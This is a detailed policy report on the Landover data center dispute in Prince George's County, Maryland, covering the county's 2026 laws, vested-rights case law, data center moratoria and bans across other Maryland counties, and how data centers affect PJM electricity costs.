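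Oriadha told the committee that the 2021 law had "blindsided the community" and let data centers go straight to permits. This was nearly true as far as the council was concerned, since a developer with suitable zoning never had to come before it. But the law kept the requirement for a preliminary plan, which Lerner needed and got.

Her more serious accusation was that the council had passed the 2021 law to help the Landover project. In the transcript she says "unintentionally," but the rest of her remarks make sense only if she said "intentionally." The timing gives some reason for suspicion, because Lerner had already advertised the land for data centers and the search for an FBI headquarters was canceled at the time. But the law applied to much of the county, all eleven members voted for it, and Lerner did not apply until August 2023. No public evidence shows that any member had Landover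 in mind.

### What the council passed in the autumn

On November 2, WCBM reported that the council had "recently approved legislation closing a loophole in a 2021 law." Brightseat Tech Park would need the council's approval, and future data centers would face more detailed site review and more public input.

The measure WCBM described is almost certainly CB-019-2026, though WCBM did not give a bill number. Both concern the 2021 law and restore a review of the site, and the reported effect on Landover is what Oriadha's amendments were meant to achieve. A separate bill doing the same things within six weeks of the committee meeting is unlikely.

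News coverage has not reported the vote count or the exact date. WCBM reported that the council acted "roughly three months" after the July moratorium, which suggests October. Oriadha would have needed a majority, and at most seven of the eleven members had supported her moratorium.

A law that has passed may not yet be in force, so the effective date matters more than the adoption date. The 2020 tax break took effect 48 days after it was adopted. On that schedule, a law adopted on October 1 would take effect on November 18, and one adopted on October 30 would take effect on December 17. WCBM wrote that the project "must now return" to the council, which suggests the law took effect immediately, but a news report could easily use "now" for a law that was still weeks from taking effect.

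### What a site plan would let the council do

If the law only restores the ordinary detailed site plan, the council has less power over the project than WCBM and council member Shayla Adams-Stafford have suggested. WCBM describes the new requirement as if it were a vote on whether Lerner may build, and Adams-Stafford indicated that growing opposition could make it extremely difficult for the project to go forward.

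Lerner would apply to the Planning Board, not the council, and the board would hold a public hearing. The council could then review the decision, but under the *Zimmer* ruling it could not reject the plan simply because residents opposed it.

The board also could not easily use a site plan review to reject the old mall as a site for a data center, because the zoning allows one by right and the autumn law, as WCBM described it, did not change that. The board could use the review to move generators away from the apartments, for example, or to require a noise wall. Those changes would help the people next door, but many of them want the project canceled outright.

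WCBM described the project as needing the council's approval. The amendments could have created a stronger form of council approval than ordinary site plan review, but a simpler explanation is that WCBM compressed a two-stage process into one sentence.

Lerner already has the final plat, which normally comes after approval of a detailed site plan. The code allows the reverse order in some cases, so the sequence alone should not stop the review. But if the board required changes that moved the lot lines, Lerner might need a new plat.

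### Whether Lerner can keep the old rules

Maryland gives landowners vested rights unusually late in the development process. In *Prince George's County v. Sunrise Development* (1993), the state's highest court held that an owner needs a valid permit and must have made a substantial start on construction before the law changes. An ordinary member of the public must be able to see the work and recognize it as the start of a building. The developer had a permit and had done a little foundation work, but the court decided this was not enough. The court had applied a similar rule in *Richmond Corporation v. Board of County Commissioners* (1969), which also came from Prince George's County.

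Lerner is much further from a vested right than Sunrise was. It has a preliminary plan and a final plat, but neither is a building permit. According to Adams-Stafford, it had not applied for one by late 2025, and in November 2026 Abamu described the site as overgrown with grass and weeds. The mall's demolition in 2006 would not help, because nobody was building a data center then. Money spent on engineers, lawyers and planning applications generally does not count toward a vested right either.

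A council can protect more projects than the court's rule requires, as Prince George's did when it replaced its zoning ordinance in 2022. Without Oriadha's amendments, Lerner could have argued that the council also meant to protect projects approved under the 2021 exemption. If the final law includes the amendments, they should rule out that argument.

The laws could not take away a right that the state constitution protects. If a developer had a valid permit and a half-finished building, the council could not require a site plan just by declaring that the start date did not matter. No such data center has come to public attention in the county, and the Landover project clearly is not one.

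Lerner might argue instead that the council had singled it out. Oriadha's remarks to the committee would support that argument, because she said that the old law had helped the Landover project and that the bill would fix a "huge wrong." The county could answer that the amendments apply to every data center in the same position, and Blegay had counted two other large projects going through the process in 2025. The law also still allows Lerner to build a data center, offices or shops on its land. A court would probably see another review as a lighter burden than a ban.

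Under the *Sunrise* rule, the permit hold mattered even though Lerner seemed in no hurry. Without the hold, the company could have sought a permit and started visible construction before the council changed the law. A few months of construction could have given it the right it had not gained from two years of planning.

### How the site plan and the moratorium fit together

In July, the moratorium's pause on detailed site plans did not affect the Landover project, because the project did not need one. The autumn law changed that, and if Lerner needs a site plan but the moratorium bars it from applying for one, the project cannot proceed while the moratorium lasts.

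Whether that is right depends on the adopted text of the moratorium, which published accounts describe differently. The table shows what the new law changes under each reading, leaving aside Braveboy's permit hold.

| What the moratorium pauses | Landover before the autumn law | Landover after the autumn law |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary plans and detailed site plans | Lerner could seek permits | Frozen, because Lerner cannot apply for its site plan |
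| Preliminary plans and permits | Frozen, because Lerner could not get permits | Lerner could get a site plan approved, but still no permits |
| Only the operation of a finished data center | Lerner could seek permits | Lerner could seek a site plan, then permits |

The top row is the most likely reading and follows Nature Forward's account. The middle row follows the version the council took up on June 29, and the bottom row is a literal reading of the July 7 title. Under either of the first two readings, Lerner cannot break ground until the moratorium ends.

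The new law would have had a modest effect by itself. Nature Forward estimates that a site plan takes about four months, so Lerner would have lost most of a year even with an appeal to the council. Under the moratorium, Lerner must wait up to 20 months from early November 2026 before it can even apply.

The council may have intended this. CB-019-2026 had been in committee since the spring, and Oriadha sponsored both measures. Almost nobody needed a site plan in July, so pausing them makes more sense if members expected to require them again in the autumn. But the timing does not prove that they planned it, and the vesting amendments became public only in September.

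Lerner's best option may be to argue that the new law ended the moratorium. If a court agreed, Lerner could apply for approval of its site plan the next day.

The argument has weaknesses besides the fact that a site plan barely affects how a data center operates. In its June 29 agenda entry, the Prince George's County Council said the pause would last while members considered "comprehensive legislation" on zoning, siting and construction. Repealing one exemption is hardly comprehensive, and planning staff had objected that even Fisher's longer amendment was not. Oriadha, who wanted to keep the moratorium, would also have had no reason to push a bill that ended it.

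People involved in the dispute seem to have assumed that the moratorium remained in effect. Beth Landry of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an environmental group, told 7News, the television station WCBM cited, that Landover should have to meet any new standards in place "if and when a moratorium is lifted." Her comment shows how opponents understood the law, but it would carry little weight in court. The council may have settled the question in the bill itself.

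### The bills on neighborhood meetings and wider rules

A companion bill, CB-020-2026, would require developers to hold a neighborhood meeting before applying for land-use approvals. Nature Forward lists it as introduced in March alongside Oriadha's bill, but it is unclear whether it passed. WCBM's mention of "greater opportunities for public input" could refer to this bill, but it could also refer to the hearing that comes with a site plan.

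If CB-020-2026 passed, it could matter at Landover because Lerner now needs to file a new application. Neighbors would hear from the company before it settled its design, earlier than they would through any hearing. But a meeting requirement gives them no vote, and a developer can sit through an angry meeting and still file the same plan. County officials sat through a similarly angry meeting in Landover in October 2025.

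Adams-Stafford's bill is potentially more important. In July she told The Banner that she was drafting legislation based on the Task Force's recommendations, with provisions on environmental and energy problems. She said she had been fighting to keep hyperscale data centers out of residential areas in her district and across the county. Because the bill would also set rules on siting and infrastructure, it would be much closer than Fisher's amendment or Oriadha's bill to the comprehensive law that the moratorium anticipates.

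There is no public sign that the council had passed the bill by early December 2026. If it does pass, it will probably end the moratorium and allow Lerner to apply for site plan approval. The bill's details would then determine whether the Landover campus could go ahead. A rule barring hyperscale data centers near homes could stop the campus if it covered projects with existing approvals. Rules on noise, water and backup generators could allow the campus but make it more expensive.

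The strict permanent rules that many opponents have asked for since 2025 are also the most likely thing to end the pause before July 2028. Landry's demand that Landover follow new building standards depends on someone writing those standards, because the autumn law, as WCBM described it, changes who reviews a project but not the limits on noise or emissions. Campaigners who want a complete ban have less reason to hurry a bill that would regulate the industry.

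### The permit hold after September 30

The permit hold was due to end on September 30, about two weeks after the committee meeting. Under the approach in Order 1-2026, a hold lapses on its end date unless another order changes it, and no publicly known order extends this hold past September.

Braveboy may well have extended the hold again. She had already done so three times, once after a lapse of 22 days, and in October the council still had not passed the wide-ranging law she was waiting for. In November, Abamu described data centers in the county as paused and the Landover project as "on hold," but the moratorium and the new law could explain both descriptions even without another extension.

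WCBM's report, however, is weak evidence that the hold on permits was no longer in force. It treated the change in the 2021 law as the main obstacle to Landover and did not mention an order from Braveboy. A reporter writing about the project's prospects would have had good reason to mention a hold that was still in force, but a two-minute local news story leaves out a great deal.

If the hold did lapse, Lerner could have applied to DPIE, the county's permitting department, from October 1, unless the moratorium also covered permits. The company would have had a few weeks at most before the council acted, or somewhat longer if the law took effect late. Filing an application would not have been enough under *Sunrise*, because Lerner also needed to receive a permit and then do substantial work on the site. It would be very unusual for a data center campus to get that far in a few weeks, and Abamu's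 description of the weeds in early November suggests that Lerner did not.

The hold matters less now that Lerner needs a site plan, because DPIE cannot properly issue permits until that plan is approved, whether or not Braveboy tells it to stop. If the new law has not yet taken effect, however, extending the hold would still be the most direct protection against a last attempt to use the exemption.

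### The project's status in December 2026

The headline on Abamu's November 7 story for NPR credited Taylor Frazier McCollum with helping to block a $5 billion data center, but the story itself said the project was on hold. Five days earlier, WCBM had written that it was "not officially dead." Both descriptions fit the legal position better than the headline does, because Lerner has not publicly withdrawn the plan, and the preliminary plan and final plat appear to remain valid.

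Calling the project "blocked" is fair if it means that Lerner cannot start building now. If the moratorium runs its full term and covers site plans, Lerner cannot apply until July 2028. If the Planning Board then takes four months, as Nature Forward estimates, it would decide around November 2028. An appeal to the council and building permit review would probably delay any construction until 2029.

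That schedule could shorten if the council passes Adams-Stafford's bill or something like Fisher's, or if Lerner persuades a court that the moratorium has already ended. It could also no longer matter if Lerner sells the land or decides to build something else. To end the plan itself, the council would probably have to change the site's zoning or pass a ban that applies to approved projects. According to Abamu, Frazier McCollum now wants a full ban on the Landover project and other data centers.

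## Pauses and bans in other Maryland counties

After Prince George's County voted for its two-year moratorium, Spotlight PA (2026) carried an article that called the county "the most restrictive jurisdiction for data centers across Maryland." The article also said the county was the latest to pause development, after Montgomery, Frederick and Baltimore counties did so "in recent weeks." Inside Climate News described the moratorium as the longest in the state. Of these claims, only the one about length is consistent with the other counties' measures, and it needs a qualification.

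By the end of November 2026, at least ten of Maryland's 24 county-level governments (23 counties and Baltimore City) had adopted a pause or a ban. These measures stop different steps of the approval process, and some would not have stopped a project as far along as Brightseat Tech Park.

### Montgomery County and the Dickerson campus

Montgomery County, which borders Prince George's to the northwest, had at least four data centers, but its zoning code did not mention them. The county classed them as cable communications systems, which could be built anywhere, according to MoCo Monitor's *Elrich Signs Six-Month Data Center Development Moratorium* (2026), a digest of a council member's email. In January 2026, Council President Natali Fani-González and two colleagues proposed Montgomery County Council's *Zoning Text Amendment (ZTA) 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026), which would have defined data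 centers as a land use and allowed them in certain zones as a conditional use, meaning each would need its own approval.

The obvious test case for the bill was a campus that Atmosphere Data Centers, a California company, wanted to build in Dickerson, at a decommissioned coal-fired power plant on the Potomac River. The plant is next to the Agricultural Reserve, a large area that the county protects for farming. Wallace and Cirner (2026), the company's lawyers, described the site as about 110 acres of industrial land that Atmosphere had contracted to buy. Bisnow's *Next Door To Data Center Alley* gives the planned power as 300 megawatts, a little over a third of what Lerner has proposed at Landover.

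Atmosphere said it generally supported stricter standards but did not want a pause. In early February, County Executive Marc Elrich told a reporter that he might ask the council for a six-month pause, partly to keep companies from rushing through approvals before the rules changed. The remark surprised his staff, according to The Banner. Scott Wallace, one of Atmosphere's lawyers, told the council later that month that a moratorium would "significantly delay, and quite possibly derail, the project."

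Elrich acted without the council and signed an executive order on June 12. Montgomery County (2026) had announced it the day before as a six-month pause on accepting and processing permit applications for new data centers. The order was almost the same as Braveboy's permit hold and had the same limit. Elrich acknowledged to WTOP that the planning board could continue its work with Atmosphere, though the company would not get a permit until the order expired in December.

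Council members had meanwhile introduced two moratorium bills. Evan Glass's Bill 19-26 proposed six months, and Will Jawando and Kristin Mink's Bill 24-26 proposed two years. MoCo Monitor's *Council Hearing Set on Two-Year Data Center Permit Moratorium* (2026) described the two-year bill as the only proposal that would cover Dickerson, and put the campus's water use at up to 69,300 gallons a day. That description came from an email by Jawando, who had a reason to stress the difference because he was running against Glass for county executive. GCAAR, which has 11,000 members in real estate, opposed both bills in its *Testimony of the Greater Capital Area Association of REALTORS®* (2026).

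In July, Atmosphere appealed Elrich's order, arguing that he had exceeded his authority. In a July 15 memo, *Data Center Legislation* (2026), council leaders Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles proposed writing the moratorium into law and completely rewriting the zoning amendment. The new version would define a hyperscale data center and prohibit it in every zone of the county, instead of listing where data centers could go. They called this a "bridge" to a fuller set of rules.

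The council adopted both measures on July 28. The moratorium passed 11-0 and lasts 18 months, a compromise between the two bills, according to MyMCMedia's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months*. It runs until early 2028 and does not affect existing data centers.

Both depend on the 25-megawatt definition that the council adopted the same day. The definition counts a group of buildings together, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting a campus into smaller data centers. But a single 20-megawatt building falls outside it. Food & Water Watch's *Montgomery County, MD Unanimously Passes 18-Month Moratorium on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) reported that campaigners now want rules for these smaller data centers too. Prince George's has the opposite problem, because its zoning category has no power threshold.

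Montgomery's zoning law matters more than its moratorium in the long run. Nature Forward identifies the law as Ordinance 20-35 and describes it as an indefinite prohibition that took effect on August 17. If Montgomery's council does nothing before the moratorium expires, large data centers will still be illegal in every zone, whereas developers could pursue them again in Prince George's if its council did nothing.

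Montgomery's council has said that a more extensive zoning law will follow the prohibition, which county leaders do not describe as permanent. Elrich said of data centers that he believed "it is possible to do them right." The Dickerson project cannot proceed until the new law is in place.

The Banner wrote that the moratorium may be harder to challenge than the order because it went through the full legislative process with public hearings. Fani-González went further, telling the newspaper after the vote that Atmosphere "can't appeal it," but a developer can still challenge a law in court. Prince George's lacks the same protection because its moratorium is a resolution and its permit hold is an executive order like the one Atmosphere appealed.

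Atmosphere's chief executive, Chuck McBride, said he was disappointed. In a letter to the council eleven days before the vote, the company had promised to spend more than $70 million on a substation and said neither taxpayers nor electricity customers would pay for it. The promise covers the cost of connecting the campus, but not the effect that 300 megawatts of new demand might have on power prices across the region.

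### Frederick County's blocked referendum

Frederick County, northwest of Montgomery, already has a large data center campus under construction near Adamstown. *How One Maryland Community Is Fighting Data Centers and Defending Democracy* (Stimpson, 2026) describes cranes, data centers and dozens of diesel generators less than a mile from Carroll Manor Elementary School. The article appeared on the website of the Sierra Club, whose local group supported the opponents. Residents had objected since 2021, but the dispute grew much larger when the county proposed to open more land to data centers.

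On December 23, 2025, the county council adopted a map with a new data center zone of 2,600 acres, about 30 times the size of the Landover site and almost twice what the county's planning commission had recommended. According to Stimpson, developers could build within 500 feet of homes, nursing homes and schools. Opponents called the vote "the Christmas massacre," said Betty Law, a retired engineer.

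The council was also considering taxes on data centers. WFMD's *Frederick County Council Approves Data Centers Overlay Bill* quotes one speaker who warned that a tax could cost the county needed revenue. Brett Simmons of Monrovia replied, in effect, that people near Eastalco, the old aluminum smelter site by Adamstown, were already burdened. He thought taxing the equipment could reduce what homeowners owed.

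County officials described the zone as a limit on data centers because it confined them to one area. Opponents viewed it as opening 2,600 acres of farmland to data centers. An overlay zone can do both, so the argument was about its size and how close it came to homes.

Elizabeth Bauer, a retired human resources director, organized a committee to put the map to a public vote in November 2026. Its volunteers had two months to collect signatures from 7 percent of the county's registered voters, or more than 15,000. They went door to door and collected more than 21,000. Unlike the Landover petition, this one had legal force, and officials certified the referendum.

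In late April, several developers and large landowners went to court to stop the vote on the zoning decision. The Supreme Court of Maryland then ruled that the decision could not go on the ballot, according to WCBM's *More Maryland counties take action, pausing data center development* (July 8, 2026).

After the ruling, County Executive Jessica Fitzwater ordered the county to stop accepting and processing new data center applications until December 31. She said the number of signatures collected in the referendum campaign showed that many residents had "real concerns," and that the pause would let the county consider a state report on the industry's effects.

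Fitzwater's order is one of the weakest Maryland measures. It covers only new applications, so it does not stop the campus near Adamstown, and it leaves the 2,600-acre zone in place. When it expires, developers can apply to build in the zone under the map that residents tried to overturn. By early December, the order had less than four weeks left.

### Baltimore County's pause and its extension

In 2024, Baltimore County, which surrounds most of Baltimore City, voted to allow data centers in its southeast and southwest corners. It reversed course after a developer announced a plan to turn a vacant Social Security building in Woodlawn into a 150-megawatt data center on 42 acres. As at Landover, residents asked why the project should go to a mostly nonwhite area that already had more than its share of pollution. Pat Young, the council member for Woodlawn, said he and his colleagues had not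 understood in 2024 how data centers would affect infrastructure, water and power.

Young introduced Bill 3-26, and all six of his colleagues joined as sponsors. The council passed it unanimously on February 2, 2026. The bill required the Planning Board to study the effects of data centers, hold a public hearing and recommend rules. Meanwhile, the county could not accept or approve development plans, zoning petitions, permits or other approvals for data centers, according to the inventory *Maryland Moratoria*.

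The bill also applied retroactively to January 5, the day Young introduced it, so that no developer could win an approval while the council debated. This may not have been necessary, because The Banner reported that nobody had asked for a permit for the Woodlawn site before the vote. The developer's lawyer did say, however, that his client was close to an agreement with a data center operator. Baltimore County therefore stopped its most controversial project before it had any approvals, whereas the Prince George's council first acted 18 months after the Planning Board had approved Landover.

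The pause was to end 90 days after the council received the study, or on January 1, 2027, at the latest. The study was due by October 1, and 90 days after that is December 30, so the two deadlines were only two days apart unless the Planning Board finished early. Izzy Patoka, a council member who wanted faster growth, had proposed ending the pause on August 30 instead, but the council rejected the proposal 5-2.

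Patoka also sponsored a bill with David Marks to repeal the 2024 zoning for data centers. Baltimore County Council's *Pending Legislation* lists it as withdrawn. The Banner noted that the repeal would have left the zoning code without rules on where data centers could go, so it might not have achieved much. But unless the 2024 rules are repealed or replaced, they will apply again when the pause ends.

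County staff presented a 51-page draft of the study in July. It recommended limiting data centers mostly to industrial land, banning them on farmland and within 750 feet of homes, and ending approval by right. An administrative law judge would review each project proposed for an overburdened or underserved community. Developers would have to show that utilities had enough capacity, and they could not receive county financial incentives. These rules would be a serious obstacle for a site like Landover, which has apartment complexes around it.

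An expanded council would take office in December, and Marks told The Banner (2026) that "a lame-duck council probably shouldn't be rushing through" the recommendations. He first proposed extending the pause by six months, then to December 2027. Seven of the nine Democratic candidates for the new council had already called for a full year.

Kelly Schulz of the Maryland Tech Council told WMAR-2 News that county council members were proposing a longer pause before they had the study. She was right about the order of events, and the county council had justified the original pause as time to study data centers. But Marks's point about the new council did not depend on the study's findings.

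The Baltimore County Council passed the one-year extension on September 22 (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). Before that vote, CBS News reported in *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027* that the pause would run through the end of 2027. The full pause would therefore last almost 23 months from the original vote in February.

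### Harford County's ban

Harford County, northeast of Baltimore, banned data centers outright on June 9, 2026, four weeks before the vote in Prince George's. The owner of the Mountain Branch golf course in Joppa wanted a hyperscale campus built on his land. *How 2 political outsiders led the push* (Bansil, 2026) credits the ban to a campaign led by Krissy Flatau and Bryan Cornell, whose 17-acre property adjoins the course. In mid-September, Harford was the only Maryland county with a permanent ban.

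County Executive Bob Cassilly proposed the ban in May as emergency legislation, Bill 26-011, and the council passed it unanimously. It took effect as soon as he signed it. Cassilly said the county had looked for a way to allow data centers while protecting residents but had not found one.

Steven Overbay of the county's economic development office told the council that a single hyperscale data center could use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, about the number of households in Harford. At 800 homes per megawatt, that is a 125-megawatt data center, less than half the size of the one planned at Dickerson.

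Jimmy Paquette, a resident who supported the restrictions, said the bill's weakness is that it does not define a data center. He pointed out that Harford already has a small data center for telecommunications, which has caused no trouble, and predicted that a judge would ask the county what exactly it had banned. CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers* also carried a statement from the Maryland Tech Council, which opposes data center restrictions generally and called the bill "vague, legally dubious."

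### Shorter pauses elsewhere

Washington County, in western Maryland, approved a yearlong moratorium in June, according to The Banner. The Baltimore City Council voted on May 11 for a one-year pause on building data centers of 10 megawatts or more and ordered a nine-month study, Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) reported. By late September, the council was considering permanent rules while the pause continued, according to *What we learned this week about Baltimore's plans for data centers* (Opilo, 2026).

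Worcester County's 12-month pause, Resolution 26-18, covers pending applications as well as future ones and suspends cases before the county's Board of Zoning Appeals. The county is on the Atlantic coast, and the pause also covers cable landing stations, the buildings where undersea cables come ashore. The county said the commissioners could rescind the pause early.

Howard County, between Baltimore and Washington, passed a more detailed measure in June, Bill 31-2026, sponsored by council member Christiana Rigby. Howard County Council's *S.M.A.R.T. (Strategic Moratorium for Assessing Responsible Technology) Siting Act* (2026) bars the planning department from accepting plans for new data centers and bars developers from presenting a data center as some other permitted use. A task force has 12 months to recommend zoning rules. The county's existing rules for data processing date from 1993,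 when the equipment was far smaller.

The act lets owners change development plans the county has already approved, and it exempts government agencies, public schools, the community college and libraries. It ends when the council has the task force's recommendations and has passed new zoning, when the county finishes a general rezoning, or on November 2, 2027, whichever comes first. An earlier draft set the limit at 18 months from the effective date. An amendment replaced that with the fixed date, which shortened the limit by about three months.

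Howard County has less revenue at stake than some neighboring counties expect to get from data centers. It collected about $552,000 from them in the 2025 tax year, The Banner reported. That is 4 percent of the $13.7 million a year that Lerner promised from Landover alone in its project booklet.

On July 20, all the members of the council in Anne Arundel County, which borders Prince George's on the east, introduced a bill to ban data centers in every zone that allowed them. On September 21, they replaced that text with a 15-month moratorium. Gellman (2026), in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*, reported that the moratorium exempts expansions of existing data centers such as Sandy Farms in Severn.

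The final version of Anne Arundel County Council's *Bill No. 63-26* (2026) has large exemptions. Projects can go ahead if the developer filed a plan before the moratorium began, and so can any later applications connected to that plan. Owners of existing data centers can also build new phases on neighboring land. The council took its final vote on October 5, but the law did not take effect until November 26, so anyone who had followed the debate since July had four months to file a plan and avoid the moratorium. Howard County's act also left time to file, because it took effect 61 days after enactment. Baltimore County avoided this problem by backdating its pause.

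The provision ending Anne Arundel's moratorium is better drafted than the one starting it. The moratorium lasts until January 31, 2028, or until a law takes effect that "comprehensively regulates" data centers and follows the recommendations of a new work group. The work group must report within ten months, which leaves the council about four months to legislate. A partial law clearly would not count, so developers there would have trouble arguing, as Lerner could in Prince George's, that restoring one review step ended the moratorium. The wording also prevents a gap between when new rules are adopted and when they take effect.

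Anne Arundel's council also used the bill to repeal a property tax break for data centers. The moratorium in Prince George's left that county's tax break in place.

### The measures compared

The table treats the Prince George's moratorium as covering planning applications but not permits, which fall under Braveboy's order. This is the likelier reading of the moratorium. The lengths shown are maximums, except for measures with no end date.

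| Place and measure | Adopted | Length | What it stops | What it leaves alone | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore County, Bill 3-26 and extension | February 2 and September 22, 2026 | About 23 months in all | Plans, zoning petitions, permits and other approvals | Approvals from before January 5, 2026 | End of 2027 |
| Baltimore City | May 11, 2026 | 1 year | Construction of data centers of 10 MW or more | Smaller data centers | After a year |
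| Harford, Bill 26-011 | June 9, 2026 | Permanent | All new data centers | No exemptions reported | Only by repeal or court ruling |
| Montgomery, executive order | June 12, 2026 | 6 months | Permits | Planning reviews | Replaced by the council's moratorium |
| Washington County | June 2026 | 1 year | New data center development | No exemptions reported | June 2027 |
| Howard, Bill 31-2026 | June 2026 | About 15 months | New development plans | Changes to approved plans; public bodies | New zoning, general rezoning, or November 2, 2027 |
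| Frederick, executive order | About July 1, 2026 | 6 months | New applications | Projects already under way | December 31, 2026 |
| Prince George's, CR-066-2026 | July 7, 2026 | 2 years | Preliminary plans and detailed site plans | Permits | Data center law, or July 2028 |
| Worcester, Resolution 26-18 | July 21, 2026 | 1 year | Pending and future permits; zoning appeals | No exemptions reported | July 2027, or earlier if rescinded |
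| Montgomery, Bill 19-26 | July 28, 2026 | 18 months | Permits for data centers of 25 MW or more | Existing and smaller data centers | Early 2028 |
| Montgomery, Ordinance 20-35 | July 28, 2026 | No end date | Data centers of 25 MW or more in every zone | Existing and smaller data centers | New zoning law |
| Anne Arundel, Bill 63-26 | October 5, 2026 | About 14 months from November 26 | New applications of every kind | Plans already filed; new phases of existing data centers | Comprehensive law, or January 31, 2028 |

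In July 2026 Lerner's project had an approved preliminary plan but no permits, so the pauses in Baltimore County, Montgomery and Worcester, which all cover permits, would have stopped it. Harford's ban probably would have too, since Lerner had no vested right to build. Anne Arundel's moratorium would have let the project through, because it protects applications connected to an earlier plan. The effect of Howard's would have depended on whether the county had already approved a site development plan. In Prince George's, the council left stopping such projects to Braveboy until it restored the detailed site plan in the autumn.

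### Whether the pause was the longest

Prince George's County's moratorium can last up to two years, the longest maximum any Maryland government has adopted in a single vote. In July, no other county had a pause nearly as long. Since September, Baltimore County's has been only about a month shorter, if its two votes count as one pause. The Prince George's moratorium also has the latest end date, July 2028, about five months after those in Montgomery and Anne Arundel expire.

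Inside Climate News was correct when it reported that Prince George's had the longest pause, and the claim still holds for pauses with a fixed limit. Montgomery's zoning law has no expiration date, though the county's leaders call it a bridge, meaning that they intend it to be temporary. If the council takes three years to agree on new zoning, large data centers will have been illegal in Montgomery for longer than the Prince George's moratorium can last.

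The maximum is also a poor guide to how long a pause will last. The Prince George's council can end its moratorium at any time by passing a broad enough law. Anne Arundel's council cannot do so until its work group makes recommendations, because it barred itself from considering other data center legislation before then, except in an emergency.

### Whether it was the most restrictive

This claim was wrong on the day of the vote because Harford had already banned data centers permanently, which is more restrictive than a two-year pause on some applications. A court might eventually find Harford's undefined ban too vague to enforce, but nobody had tested it by July.

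The weaker claim that Prince George's had the most restrictive pause is more plausible. If Braveboy's hold and the council's moratorium count together, the county was blocking both planning applications and permits for data centers of any size. But Baltimore County had been blocking both since February under a single law, which also covered zoning petitions. Prince George's was stricter only in how long the council's part of the pause could last.

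Three weeks later, Montgomery County also became stricter than Prince George's for data centers above 25 megawatts, but a 10-megawatt building was still harder to get approved in Prince George's.

### Whether it was the latest to join

The July vote was the most recent in the state when the article appeared, but Prince George's first pauses date from September 2025, almost five months before Baltimore County acted. *Maryland Moratoria* lists no earlier pause. Howard's council cited Prince George's in the preamble to its own act as one of the places that had already taken steps to pause or study data centers.

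Frederick might also have a claim to the first moratorium. In February 2026, months before Fitzwater's order, The Banner wrote that both Frederick and Prince George's had "previously implemented" moratoriums. The inventory, which covers the state up to April, has no entry for Frederick. Howard's preamble is vaguer, listing Frederick among counties that had "implemented or considered" pauses or limits. The newspaper may have meant a short halt that the inventory omits, or the new zone that confined data centers to one area. Either way, Prince George's was among the first counties to adopt a moratorium.

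The description of the other three counties was also partly wrong. Montgomery and Frederick had paused data centers within the previous month, but Baltimore County had paused them in February.

### Pauses in other states

By late July 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, had counted 54 local data center moratoriums across the country and at least 15 states that had considered statewide ones, according to S&P Global. Maryland governments had adopted eight local pauses by then, which would be about one in seven if the Center counted them all. New York went furthest at the state level. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to hold certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more until officials finish a review of their effects, for which she set no deadline. The order doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs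 nothing from the state agency may be able to continue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, although headlines called the order a statewide moratorium. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, proposed regulations in September but no statewide pause, according to Willis and Wintrode's *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (2026). That left the decision to Maryland's counties. Counties' legal position varies greatly by state. Venable found that Maryland's counties had more room to act than Virginia's, and Beck (2026), in *Texas County Walks Back Data Center Ban After $100M Suit*, reported that a rural Texas county retreated from its moratorium within weeks after a developer sued it for more than $100 million.

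## What the state and the regional grid decide

Council chair Krystal Oriadha was right that the electric grid does not follow county lines. Pepco, which delivers power to most of the county, buys and sells in a market that covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM Interconnection runs that market and the region's high-voltage lines. Its territory includes northern Virginia, so a new data center in Loudoun County can raise a Landover household's electric bill.

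### Which charges a data center can raise

A household's electricity bill combines several charges, and different regulators oversee them.

| Charge | What it pays for | Who oversees it | How a new data center can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Local wires, poles and substations | Maryland Public Service Commission | The utility builds local equipment and shares the cost among its customers |
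| Transmission | High-voltage lines | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), with PJM planning the lines | PJM orders new lines, and customers in several states may pay for them |
| Capacity | Power plants' promise to be available when demand peaks | FERC, through PJM's auction | Higher forecast demand raises the price of all capacity |
| Energy | The electricity itself | FERC, through PJM's daily markets | More expensive plants run more often |

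Under current policies, all customers share the cost of expanding and maintaining the system, News From The States reported. Data centers pay these charges too, so one that moved in where the lines had spare capacity could lower other customers' bills by covering part of the fixed costs. Other customers pay more when the utility has to build something new and the data center pays for only part of it.

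Distribution costs mostly stay within a utility's territory in one state, while the other three charges cross state lines. That limits what Maryland's commission can do about Virginia's data centers. It may also limit what the commission can do about Landover, because an 820-megawatt campus would probably connect directly to high-voltage lines.

### How forecasts raise the price of capacity

The capacity charge has changed the most. PJM forecasts how much electricity its customers will need at the busiest hour of a future year, adds a reserve, and holds an auction to secure enough power plants. Plant owners submit offers with a price, as do companies that can pay customers to cut their use. PJM accepts the lowest offers first. It pays every accepted bidder the price at which supply meets its demand, including owners who would have run their old plants for much less.

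A small increase in forecast demand can be expensive because, when supply is tight, it raises the price of every megawatt in the auction. The forecast also includes unfinished data centers, so households can start paying for a data center's effect on the market before the center opens.

In July 2026, PJM held its capacity auction for the year from June 2028 to May 2029. The price reached the limit set by federal regulators, $325 per megawatt of capacity per day (PJM, 2026). PJM bought $16.4 billion of capacity but was still 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard, which allows for one shortage every ten years. The shortfall leaves PJM with thinner reserves but does not make blackouts certain. The previous auction, in December 2025, also fell short by about 6,500 megawatts.

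PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) attributes most of the growth in forecast demand since then to large new customers. It also estimates that without the limit the price would have been $554.72 and the total cost $29.7 billion.

The July auction brought in only about 525 megawatts from new power plants and upgrades to old ones, even though high prices are supposed to attract new plants. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes investors' reluctance to uncertainty about how many data centers will open and whether PJM will change the market's rules. The price limit may also discourage them. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that a new plant needs "significantly more" than $325 to be worth building.

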